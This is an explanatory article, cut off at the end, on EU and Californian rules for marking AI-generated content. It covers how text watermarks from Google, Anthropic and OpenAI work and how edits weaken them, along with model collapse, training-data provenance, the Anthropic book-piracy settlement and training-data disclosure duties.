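Creators do benefit from these rules. On the question-and-answer page of its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission lists rightsholders and other creators among the beneficiaries of marking, and rightsholders among the more than 187 participants in drafting the Code. A photo agency can use the marks to keep AI pictures out of a collection it advertises as human-made. An illustrator who suspects that a rival's "hand-drawn" work came from an image generator may be able to check.

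A mark on an AI-made picture identifies the tool, not the people whose work the model learned from. The Commission lists AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists as an example of a creative deepfake, which needs only the lighter form of disclosure. The publisher must disclose the use of AI and separately respect any copyright or other rights that apply, but Article 50 does not require it to name or pay the artists.

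A creator's own credit gets little protection either. Signatories to the Code must try to preserve existing metadata marks when their systems process a file, but the Code's glossary defines marking as something people add to AI-generated or AI-altered content. The duty therefore does not seem to cover a photographer's name on an ordinary picture that someone runs through an AI editor. The Commission also says that providers need not keep a full history of a file.

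California's privacy rules can make it harder for artists to get credit. A name is personal information, so an AI provider's detector has to withhold it, even when the artist added it for people to see. The ban on stripping covers digital signatures and data about the system that made the content, so a name will survive on a platform mainly if the platform keeps the whole signed record. Camera records may be more useful to Dible, as evidence against somebody who claims his picture, but he will have to wait until 2028 and buy a new camera to get them.

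None of these marking laws gives creators a right to payment or a way to refuse AI training. Other laws require developers to publish information about their training data, and the COPIED Act would let American creators sue over both training and tampered records. Only public lawyers, such as the attorney general, can sue under California's Act. If a platform strips a photographer's record, the photographer can ask them to act but cannot sue under the Act.

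## Watermarks in text from ChatGPT and Claude

The European marking duty covers writing as well as pictures, and in 2026 it led both Anthropic and OpenAI to put watermarks in their chatbots' text. Text is much harder to mark than pictures. A picture has so many pixels that software can change most of them slightly without anyone noticing, but a paragraph has perhaps a hundred words and readers see every one. The signal therefore has to go mostly in the choice between words that would have served equally well.

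### How a key settles the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes the weather as cold and needs a second adjective. "Sugary" would not fit, but "grey" and "overcast" both would, and a random number normally determines which of those two appears.

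A watermark replaces that random number with one the company can recompute later. The software combines a secret key with the last few words of the text (four for Claude, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*) to compute a number that looks random to anyone without the key. This number determines the next word. Because the preceding words keep changing, the software may choose "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another, as it would without a watermark. Tim Bray's *Text Watermarking* (2026) summarizes the idea as "Remember the seed", where the seed is the number from which a computer generates a random-looking sequence.

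To check a text, the company repeats the calculation at every word and sees how well the text fits the key. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a post by the French AI company Mistral about its watermark, explains this with coin flips. Someone who generates flips from a secret number can reproduce them later, and an ordinary coin would match twelve of them in a row only once in 4,096 attempts. A word is usually weaker evidence than a coin flip, because the model often had little choice, so a detector has to add up the evidence from many words.

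### Scoring in SynthID-Text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The method rests on a function *g* that gives every possible next word *w* a score, using the preceding words *c* and the key *k*:

*g*(*w*, *c*, *k*) = 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2

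A word's score depends only on the word, the words before it and the key. In a simplified version with a single round, the software draws two candidate words using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random. The full method is a tournament in which many candidates compete over many rounds, and each round has its own key. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends 20 to 30 keys.

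Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of one half each. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the round has no effect. Otherwise the word with the higher score wins.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance that "grey" appears | Chance that the chosen word scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
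| Average | | 50% | 62.5% |

The four combinations are equally common, and "grey" still appears half the time overall, so the watermark does not change how often the model chooses either word. Engineers call such a watermark distortion-free. But 62.5 percent of chosen words score 1, compared with 50 percent of words written by somebody without the key.

The detector does not need the model. It computes the score of each of the *T* words in the text and takes the average:

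*S* = (1/*T*) × [*g*(*w*₁, *c*₁, *k*) + *g*(*w*₂, *c*₂, *k*) + … + *g*(*w*_T, *c*_T, *k*)]

In *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on how to audit compliance with marking rules, a word scores 1 with probability 1/2 in unmarked text and 1/2 + *ε* in marked text. In the weather example, *ε* is 1/8.

If all 200 words of a passage were choices like this one, about 100 would score 1 in an unmarked passage and about 125 in a marked one. A detector that reports a mark when 117 or more words score 1 would wrongly flag just under 1 percent of unmarked passages and find about 89 percent of marked ones. For a 50-word passage, keeping false positives under 1 percent requires a threshold of 34, and the detector would find only about a quarter of marked passages.

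### Short passages, facts, code and edited text

Real text has far fewer free choices than this. In the one-round version, *ε* equals (1 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities produce the same word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99 percent. *C* is then about 0.98 and *ε* is about 0.005, one twenty-fifth of its value in the weather example. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the text's length, so a detector would need more than 600 times as many such words to reach the same confidence.

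Code has the same problem, because a program usually breaks if one term replaces another. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out coding as an especially difficult task for watermarks. Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive in code mainly where the choice is arbitrary, such as in programmers' comments.

Proofreading also leaves little signal, because only the corrections come from Claude. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so a novelist who has Claude translate her own book gets a strongly marked text. But a student who asks Claude for an essay and then rewrites every sentence may hand in one with no detectable mark.

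Replacing one word spoils its own score and those of the next four words, because each word's score depends on the four words before it. If an editor replaces one word in ten at random, only about 59 percent of positions keep both the original word and the four original words before it. If the editor replaces one in four, about 24 percent do. In a 400-word version of the weather example, the detector would find nearly every unedited passage, but only about 72 percent of passages with one word in ten replaced and about 12 percent with one in four replaced. Using fewer preceding words would make the watermark more resistant to editing, but Hugging Face says it would also make the watermark harder to detect.

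### The watermark that OpenAI held back

Anthropic traces this family of marks to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. OpenAI later built a text watermark and a detector for ChatGPT but released neither. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that both had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. According to company documents, the detector was 99.9 percent accurate when there was enough new text to check.

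The Journal also described two surveys. In one, people around the world supported the idea of a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival did not. The surveys point to a conflict between readers, who would gain from a mark, and some of OpenAI's customers, who would rather nobody could tell that their text came from AI. If only one company marks its text, it may lose those customers to rivals. A law that applies to every provider removes much of that disadvantage, although people can still switch to an open model that adds no mark.

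After the Journal's story, OpenAI gave its own reasons. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the company as saying that the method worked well after local changes such as paraphrasing, but not after translation or rewording by another model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. This works because the software chose each word using a context that included the characters. Once they are gone, the detector calculates almost every score from the wrong context.

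OpenAI also worried that a watermark could "disproportionately impact some groups", especially people who write in English as a second language. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* lists this risk beside the ease of circumvention. The detector would correctly identify ChatGPT's wording, but a teacher or employer might then treat help with English as cheating. This is a serious objection to letting anyone run the detector and act on the result, but a weaker reason for having no watermark, since OpenAI could have limited who used the detector, as it did two years later.

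### Different choices under the same law

Article 50 required providers to mark text in Europe, but Anthropic and OpenAI differed on how far to extend marking beyond Europe.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People using the chatbot in the EU | Marked | Marked for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users on all plans |
| People using it elsewhere | Marked | Not marked by default |
| Businesses that build on the model | Marked | Marked only if the business switches the feature on |
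| Who can check a text | Approved organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Does a result identify the user? | No | No |

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region, and it is still looking at other approaches. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several that predate the law and reach the public through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. One of these settings can make a model pick its most likely word nearly every time, which leaves almost no word choices for the watermark to influence.

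On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced its plan to watermark text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, quotes the company as saying that a regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Watermarks were to reach ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, and business customers in any country could turn them on immediately for select models. OpenAI wants these customers to decide how the watermark fits their legal obligations. This makes some sense because a company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model may itself be the provider that has to mark the output. Anthropic also tells businesses to work out what Article 50 requires of them, but the text they generate with Claude is marked whatever they conclude.

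OpenAI marks text based on where the writer is, but the law is meant to protect readers. A German who reads an article written in Texas with ChatGPT will probably be reading unmarked text, while the same article written with Claude would carry a mark. Anthropic's approach therefore covers more of what Europeans read, but it also burdens customers in countries that don't require marking.

Google was marking Gemini's text by 2024, about two years before the European duty applied. It also released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so other developers can mark their own models' output. Outsiders cannot use the open code to check text from Gemini, because that requires Google's keys. Hugging Face advises every operator to keep its settings private, since anyone who obtained them could reproduce the mark on other text.

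Anthropic currently offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI decides who gets access case by case, and says it restricts access because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The Code of Practice allows both companies to withhold text detectors from the general public for now.

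Anthropic says neither its mark nor its key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. OpenAI says its detector reports only whether a mark is present. Neither company gives up much by promising this, because ordinary text can carry so few bits that an account number would be hard to fit. The promise still matters to users and is in line with the European Commission's guidelines.

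### textGrain and its budget

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images and audio but developed a method called textGrain for text. One aim of textGrain is to keep a chatbot's answers varied. In the Gumbel-max watermark as Aaronson proposed it, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so the same request can produce the same answer every time. That would frustrate a user who asks ChatGPT for another version of a poem.

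In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, 樊 (2026) interviewed Xiang Li, a University of Pennsylvania researcher and first author of OpenAI's technical report. Li gave the example of a sentence about the weather in which the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys give "warm" a 70 percent chance, and the other half give it a 30 percent chance. Averaged over the keys, each word still appears half the time. With any one key, the model favors one word but still chooses at random, so a second request may produce the other word.

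OpenAI measures how much entropy the mark uses. Entropy is a standard measure of how open a choice is. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of one bit, and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example uses about 12 percent of the available entropy. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) explain that the operator sets a fraction *β*, and the software ties each word choice to the key as strongly as it can without using more than *β* times the available entropy. When the next word is nearly certain, as with "Mathematica", there is almost no entropy to use, so the word gets almost no mark.

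The detector gives each word a value *Y* between 0 and 1. In unmarked text every value is equally likely, while in marked text high values are more common. The detector adds up −log(1 − *Y*) over all the words. Each term averages 1 for unmarked words and grows quickly as *Y* approaches 1, so a high total suggests a mark.

### What OpenAI's figures cover

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the test results support this. With a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Those figures are for psychology, a subject that leaves a writer plenty of choice of wording. OpenAI reported that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics and other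 content with less flexibility.

The 17 percent figure in the headlines comes from a separate test in which the testers replaced words with synonyms in 400-token passages. The detector found 92 percent of the passages before any editing, 66 percent after the testers had replaced a tenth of the words and 17 percent after they had replaced a quarter. The simple 400-word example predicts about the same drop, which suggests that any mark that depends on the preceding words has this weakness, not only textGrain. Replacing every fourth word is tedious by hand but takes a few seconds with another AI model.

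Even on unedited text, OpenAI's detector misses one psychology passage in five at 200 tokens, the length from which the Code of Practice requires a mark. A false positive rate of 1 percent is also ten times the rate Gowal and colleagues used to compare image watermarks. Li added that settings tuned on English text cannot simply be reused for Chinese. The same may be true of some of the EU's 24 official languages, so the published figures may not apply to Finnish or Greek text.

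OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the documents contain no figures for the comparison. Mistral published its own test in December 2026, using passages of 256 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. With a similar loss of variety, its method detected 91 to 95 percent of marked passages and did better than both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Each company found its own method at least as good as its competitors', so a neutral comparison would be valuable.

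Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, who also work at the University of Pennsylvania, analysed the method mathematically. They consider a text of *n* words in which editing leaves the mark on a share *n*^(−*p*) of them, and in which the model's chance of choosing anything but the most likely word is about *n*^(−*q*). A larger *p* means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means fewer free choices. They prove that in very long texts a detector can find textGrain's mark only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2, whereas the condition for the Gumbel-max watermark is 2*p* + *q* below 1.

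When the model has plenty of choice, so that *q* is 0, the two conditions are the same, but they differ in constrained text. In a 10,000-word text with *q* at 1/2, the model departs from its favourite word about 1 percent of the time. By the formula, the Gumbel-max mark would remain detectable until editing had removed it from about nine words in ten, while textGrain's would be at the limit of detection before any editing. The theory ignores constant factors, so these numbers indicate the direction of the effect but are not forecasts for real documents.

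The loss is avoidable even when answers stay varied. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a toy watermark that preserves as much randomness as textGrain's and stays detectable where textGrain's does not. They also propose a better detector that uses the same word scores as OpenAI's. OpenAI could adopt something like it without changing how ChatGPT writes, which would also improve detection in text that people have already copied elsewhere.

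### Objections from writers

Many writers disliked the idea of a company treating "grey" and "overcast" as interchangeable. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that a human author may prefer one for any number of reasons, and quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who wrote that Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

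Anthropic replies that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. It compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is just as good, but someone who knows pi could tell afterwards where the moves came from. The watermark also would not make Claude use a word it would hardly have considered, such as "nubilous". Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

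Much of the published evidence comes from Google. Dathathri and colleagues sent some of Gemini's requests to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it. Over about 20 million responses, the share of positive user ratings differed by 0.01 percent. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. 404 Media objects that asking chatbot users for a thumbs-up is a poor way to judge prose, and it cites two sample answers, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing".

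404 Media is right about the test, which could have revealed a large drop in usefulness but not a subtle loss of style. The stronger argument for Anthropic is that the watermark leaves each word's overall chance of appearing unchanged, as in the weather example. Without a watermark, the choice between "grey" and "overcast" would still have depended on an ordinary random number rather than a writer's judgment. 404 Media concedes much of this, saying that its problem is "not necessarily with text watermarking but with AI-generated text altogether".

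The watermark can still affect how much a model's answers vary when people ask the same thing repeatedly, which neither of Google's tests measured. OpenAI and Mistral both designed their methods to address this problem. OpenAI also reports that its Astra model did no worse in any practically important way on a set of standard benchmarks with the watermark on, although benchmarks are a poor measure of style.

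### Objections from customers

Business customers worry what a mark will imply about their work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of communications teams that write a press release themselves and use Claude to tidy, translate or format it. The published version could then carry an AI mark.

Anthropic says light proofreading usually changes too little to be detectable, but its help page warns that proofread text can carry a mark. Whether it does depends on the length of the text and how much Claude rewrites. Translations do carry a mark, so a Portuguese company that writes its own announcement and has Claude translate it into English will publish marked text. This is close to the case that worried OpenAI in 2024.

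The company's main defence is that a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and Anthropic adds that the mark has no bearing on who owns the result. This is accurate, but it protects the Portuguese company only if whoever runs the detector has read it. Limiting access to organisations with some expertise makes this more likely.

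Other customers may switch to a different AI tool. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, Gartner analysts think the new transparency rules will make it harder for people to pass off AI text as their own, and may push employees towards AI tools that their employers have not approved. If so, watermarked text will come disproportionately from people who don't mind others knowing they used AI.

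### Who gained from each choice

By holding back its first watermark, OpenAI protected its revenue and the customers who did not want anyone to detect their use of ChatGPT. Some of those customers were cheating, and others only wanted help with their English. Teachers and readers did not get a tool that most people OpenAI surveyed wanted.

The EU-only launch still favours the same customers almost everywhere outside Europe. OpenAI can reasonably say that it is testing an unreliable technology on a limited scale, but most of its users also never have to decide whether to leave over the watermark. textGrain's entropy budget is a similar compromise. It spares users repetitive answers but makes the mark harder for checkers to find.

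Anthropic's worldwide mark does more for readers, but the company presents the worldwide scope as a consequence of its engineering, not as a commitment to them. Anthropic could stop marking text outside Europe if it finds a reliable way to limit the mark. Meanwhile, its customers outside Europe bear the risk that somebody will misread a mark that no law in their own countries requires.

Restricting access to the detectors protects writers and spares the companies the embarrassment of public errors. The ordinary readers whom Article 50 is supposed to protect benefit least. Somebody who doubts a photograph can upload it to Google's or OpenAI's public checker, but somebody who doubts an article needs a journalist or researcher with access to examine it. The companies gain evidence that they are complying with the law, and they can use their keys for their own purposes, such as keeping their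 models' writing out of the next training set.

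## What developers need to know about their own training data

Developers want to know where their training data came from because text from AI models can make the next model worse, and text they had no right to copy can lead to a lawsuit. A company that holds the key to its own text watermark can look for its model's writing on the web before it trains the next model. Nobody outside the company has to see the results of checking for either kind of text, which removes several of the problems that make marks for viewers and creators hard to design.

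### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models that developers train over and over on model output. A bell curve, or normal distribution, is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the "model" consists only of the curve's centre and its variance, a measure of spread, which starts at 1. In each round, a developer draws *n* samples from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these as the next curve. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true centre, so the variance measured around that mean is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. Each round starts from the last round's result, so the losses multiply:

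expected variance after *t* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With *n* = 100, each round loses 1 percent of the variance on average, so an average of about 37 percent is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A few runs in which the spread happens to grow pull that average up, and in a typical run only about 13 percent is left. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the average variance at 1, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36 percent. The mean also drifts, because each round's mean misses the previous one by a random amount and later rounds don't correct the error.

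According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model samples unusual events and phrasings less often than it should, so each generation loses more of them and the output becomes more repetitive.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In that experiment, each generation learned only from the one before. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

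In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't throw away their old data whenever they collect more. In their tests on language models, image models and models that generate molecular shapes, replacing the old data with generated data made each generation of models worse, but adding the generated data to everything collected before kept the error roughly level.

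If a developer fitting a bell curve keeps the original 100 samples and adds 100 generated ones each round, the new samples make up an ever smaller share of the total. With *n* samples added per round, round *t* multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*n* × *t*²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so with *n* = 100 more than 98 percent of the variance remains, however many rounds follow. Dey and Donoho (2024) found that π²/6 also limits the damage in a wide range of other statistical models.

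The weakness in this reply is that each new model has to learn from a larger dataset than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) let the data accumulate but trained every model on a sample of fixed size. The models still got worse, though slowly and without the sudden breakdown that replacing the data caused.

### What remains in dispute

By 2026, researchers largely agree on the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, and recommends keeping a sufficiently high proportion of real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the bell curve, argues that even 1 percent real data changes the outcome.

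*Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both results can be right, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Suppose a developer estimates an average from a very large dataset in which one item in 1,000 comes from a model whose own average is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation. The random error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the synthetic items leave a permanent error of 0.0001 standard deviations. The random error falls to that level at about 100 million items, and beyond that more data hardly helps. In this simple case, contamination matters mainly to the developers with the most data, who also pay the most to collect it.

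Many developers generate training data on purpose, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nvidia's framework for doing so. A developer who makes synthetic data knows which model wrote it and can discard the bad examples. Generated text on the web is more worrying because a crawled page usually comes with no such information. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that a model becomes more fragile if its synthetic data comes from a few sources rather than many, and much of the generated text online probably comes from a handful of popular chatbots. Developers can use some generated text, but they need to know which text is generated.

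### Filtering out a model's own writing

A watermark can tell developers whether a crawled page was generated by one of their own models. The developer recalculates the page's word scores with its secret key, as it would for anyone who asked it to check a text. If the total is above a threshold, the developer drops the page or tags it as generated. Liu and colleagues argue that this use avoids most of the obstacles to adopting text watermarks. Customers have no reason to leave, because the result affects only the company's next dataset and never exposes anyone.

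The detector can stay secret because its only user is the company that built it. Secrecy also harms outsiders less than usual, since a wrong answer affects the company's own model rather than someone's reputation.

Developers filtering AI text out of their training data can tolerate a watermark that editing easily removes. OpenAI's detector found the watermark in only 17 percent of passages after testers had replaced a quarter of the words. That would be a serious failure for a teacher, whose students may edit text to avoid being caught. Students' motive to cheat doesn't apply to training data, and a page that a person has rewritten heavily may be worth keeping. This argument is weaker when another AI model does the rewriting, because the filter then lets through text that no human has improved.

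The developer can also accept many false positives. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the filter would discard one human-written page in twenty, but its errors fall more or less at random, so the remaining pages would still resemble what people write. A forensic detector with the same error rate would be worse for this job because it discards the human writing that most resembles a model's, which would gradually remove plain or formulaic writers from the data.

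The filter's main defect is that it recognises only one company's key. Suppose a crawl contains 100 million pages, 2 million written by the developer's own model and 8 million by other companies' models. The filter catches 95 percent of the developer's own pages and wrongly drops 5 percent of everything else.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Pages by people | 90 million | 85.5 million |
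| Pages by the developer's own model | 2 million | 0.1 million |
| Pages by other models | 8 million | 7.6 million |
| Share that AI wrote | 10% | 8.3% |

A developer can remove almost all of its own model's writing from its training data and still barely reduce the share of AI text. To remove much more, it would need its rivals' detectors. Anthropic and OpenAI offer theirs only to approved organisations, and a company that shared its key would let a rival forge its watermark. Open models often add no watermark.

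A developer that filters its training data can miss even its own model's output. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only for users in the European Union, so a filter that looks for the mark would miss most of what ChatGPT writes for everyone else. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, so a filter at Anthropic would work much better, although it would miss text that Claude wrote before the mark existed. A developer could instead compare crawled pages with a log of everything its model has written, but it would then have to keep its customers' text for years.

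There is little public evidence that any laboratory filters its data this way. The closest thing to an example predates chatbots. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper about a text watermark, traces the idea to a 2011 method that Google Translate "presumably" used to keep its own translations out of later training data. Translation systems had the same problem early because websites published machine translations that could be mistaken for human ones. Liu and colleagues propose self-filtering but do not name a company that does it. A laboratory that did would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way.

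Liu and colleagues also point out that a private detector can help a dishonest developer. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, a company could use its watermark to recognise its own model's answers and vote for them. A company that checks only its own crawl has no such incentive to cheat, but outsiders cannot see how it uses the key.

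### The Anthropic book settlement

Developers need records of how they got each copy of a human-written book, because a watermark doesn't show whether they were entitled to copy it. A lawsuit against Anthropic shows how expensive the wrong source can be. In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company for copying their books to train Claude.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic got its copies of books. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages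 and threw the paper away.

The judge, William Alsup, considered each use of the books separately. He called training Claude on them "exceedingly transformative" and ruled that it was fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced the printed copy. But downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use, whether or not Anthropic ever trained on them.

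The ruling is narrow. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that infringing output would make it a different case. The parties also settled before an appeals court could review the decision, so it does not bind other judges.

Alsup also held gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, noting that a company claiming fair use has to prove it. Anthropic told the authors that it could not count all its copying, even for training language models. It also gave them a spreadsheet showing which collections went into which models, then took it back. But good records can help the other side too. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues from the two pirate libraries that listed titles, authors and ISBNs, which presumably made it easier to work out whose books it had taken. A developer therefore has reason to keep careful records of its sources and as much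 reason not to publish them.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in what the Associated Press called the first major AI copyright settlement (*Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved it on 20 July 2026. The district court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms, which cover 482,460 listed books from the two pirate libraries at about $3,000 each. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. By April, rightsholders had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books.

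Under the settlement, authors get the same payment for a pirated book whether Anthropic never trained on it or used it to train every version of Claude. They get nothing for a book that Anthropic only bought second-hand and scanned. They gave up claims over past copying and training, but kept any claims about Claude's past output or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Who was paid depended largely on copyright registration. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns writers about bad deals, reports that the requirement shut out large numbers of authors, some because their publishers had never registered their books. It quotes an estimate of $3,127 for each claimed book after lawyers' fees and other costs. Authors split this equally with the publisher if the contract is still in force, unless the two agree otherwise. Two law firms appealed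 over fees in August, and a class member also tried to appeal over the exclusion of unregistered books. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were still expected to go out in the week of 23 November.

The same website has a page where authors can look up books on the list and find out whether a particular company took a particular work, which developers rarely disclose. But the list exists only because authors sued. It covers only Anthropic's downloads from two sites, and a listed title shows that the company had the book, not that any model learned from it.

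### Licences on shared datasets

Developers who avoid pirate sites can still get the rights wrong, because many use datasets compiled by others and rely on the licence shown on the download page. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They traced the datasets to their creators and compared the original terms with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong.

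A commercial developer could therefore train on a dataset whose creator allowed only academic use, without seeing any warning on the page. The researchers published a tool that lets developers search for datasets by licence and source, which helps companies that want to stay within the rules. It is much less useful to someone who wrote one of the texts. The licence usually comes from whoever assembled the dataset, who may have had no right to license every item in it. An entry for a dataset of scraped web pages also doesn't identify each page's author.

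### What the disclosure laws require

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a summary of their training content, even for open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary is meant to help copyright owners, among others, exercise their rights. However, the summary does not have to list individual works, and the Commission also tried to protect trade secrets.

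How much Dible could learn about his flamingo photograph would depend on how it reached the developer.

| How the developer got the picture | What the European summary should show him |
|---|---|
| Scraped from a large photo-sharing site | The site's domain name |
| Scraped from his own small website | Probably nothing specific |
| Included in a large public dataset | The dataset's name, so he could search it if it is still online |
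| Licensed from a photo agency | Little more than that the developer licensed some data |
| Uploaded by a user of the developer's chatbot | That the developer trained on user data |

The summary gives domain names only for the top 10 percent of scraped sites, ranked by how much content the developer took from them. Small companies need to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 sites. Most photographers' own websites would fall below either cut-off. Dible could ask the company whether it had scraped his site, and the Commission recommends that companies answer such questions, but they do not have to. Even if the summary listed the photo-sharing site, he would not know whether the developer had copied his pictures from it.

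The template also requires a developer that trains on another company's model output to name the model if it is on the market. This could help a rival that suspects copying, but the developer has to know and admit what it used. Chatbot text that a crawler picked up by accident would be hard to report accurately, for the same reason it is hard to filter out.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The duty to publish them had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, and models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027.

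Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded them with a 242-item checklist. The best was for Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers were not sure, though, that Microsoft meant the document to be its official summary.

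Enforcement seems to have changed this somewhat. OpenAI says in its customer help page *EU AI Act* that it now publishes summaries for its models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The office can fine a company for a missing or inadequate summary, up to the same maximum as for breaking the marking rules. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used any particular work, so a photographer cannot expect it to determine whether their photos were used.

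California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires less detail. Developers of generative AI offered to Californians must post a high-level description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, roughly how many items the datasets contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers must also say whether the datasets include copyrighted material, but not whose it is. Almost any large model is trained on some copyrighted material, so a photographer could guess that much without reading the disclosure.

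## Marks that reveal what a model was trained on

A novelist will rarely learn from disclosure laws whether a particular model was trained on her books, and these laws give little help to an AI company that suspects a rival of training on its chatbot's answers. Both could look for evidence in the model itself. Watermarked text can leave a faint statistical trace in a model trained on it, which researchers call radioactivity. AI developers can test each other's models for this trace, and in principle an author or publisher can run much the same test on a developer's model.

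### Testing a model for radioactivity

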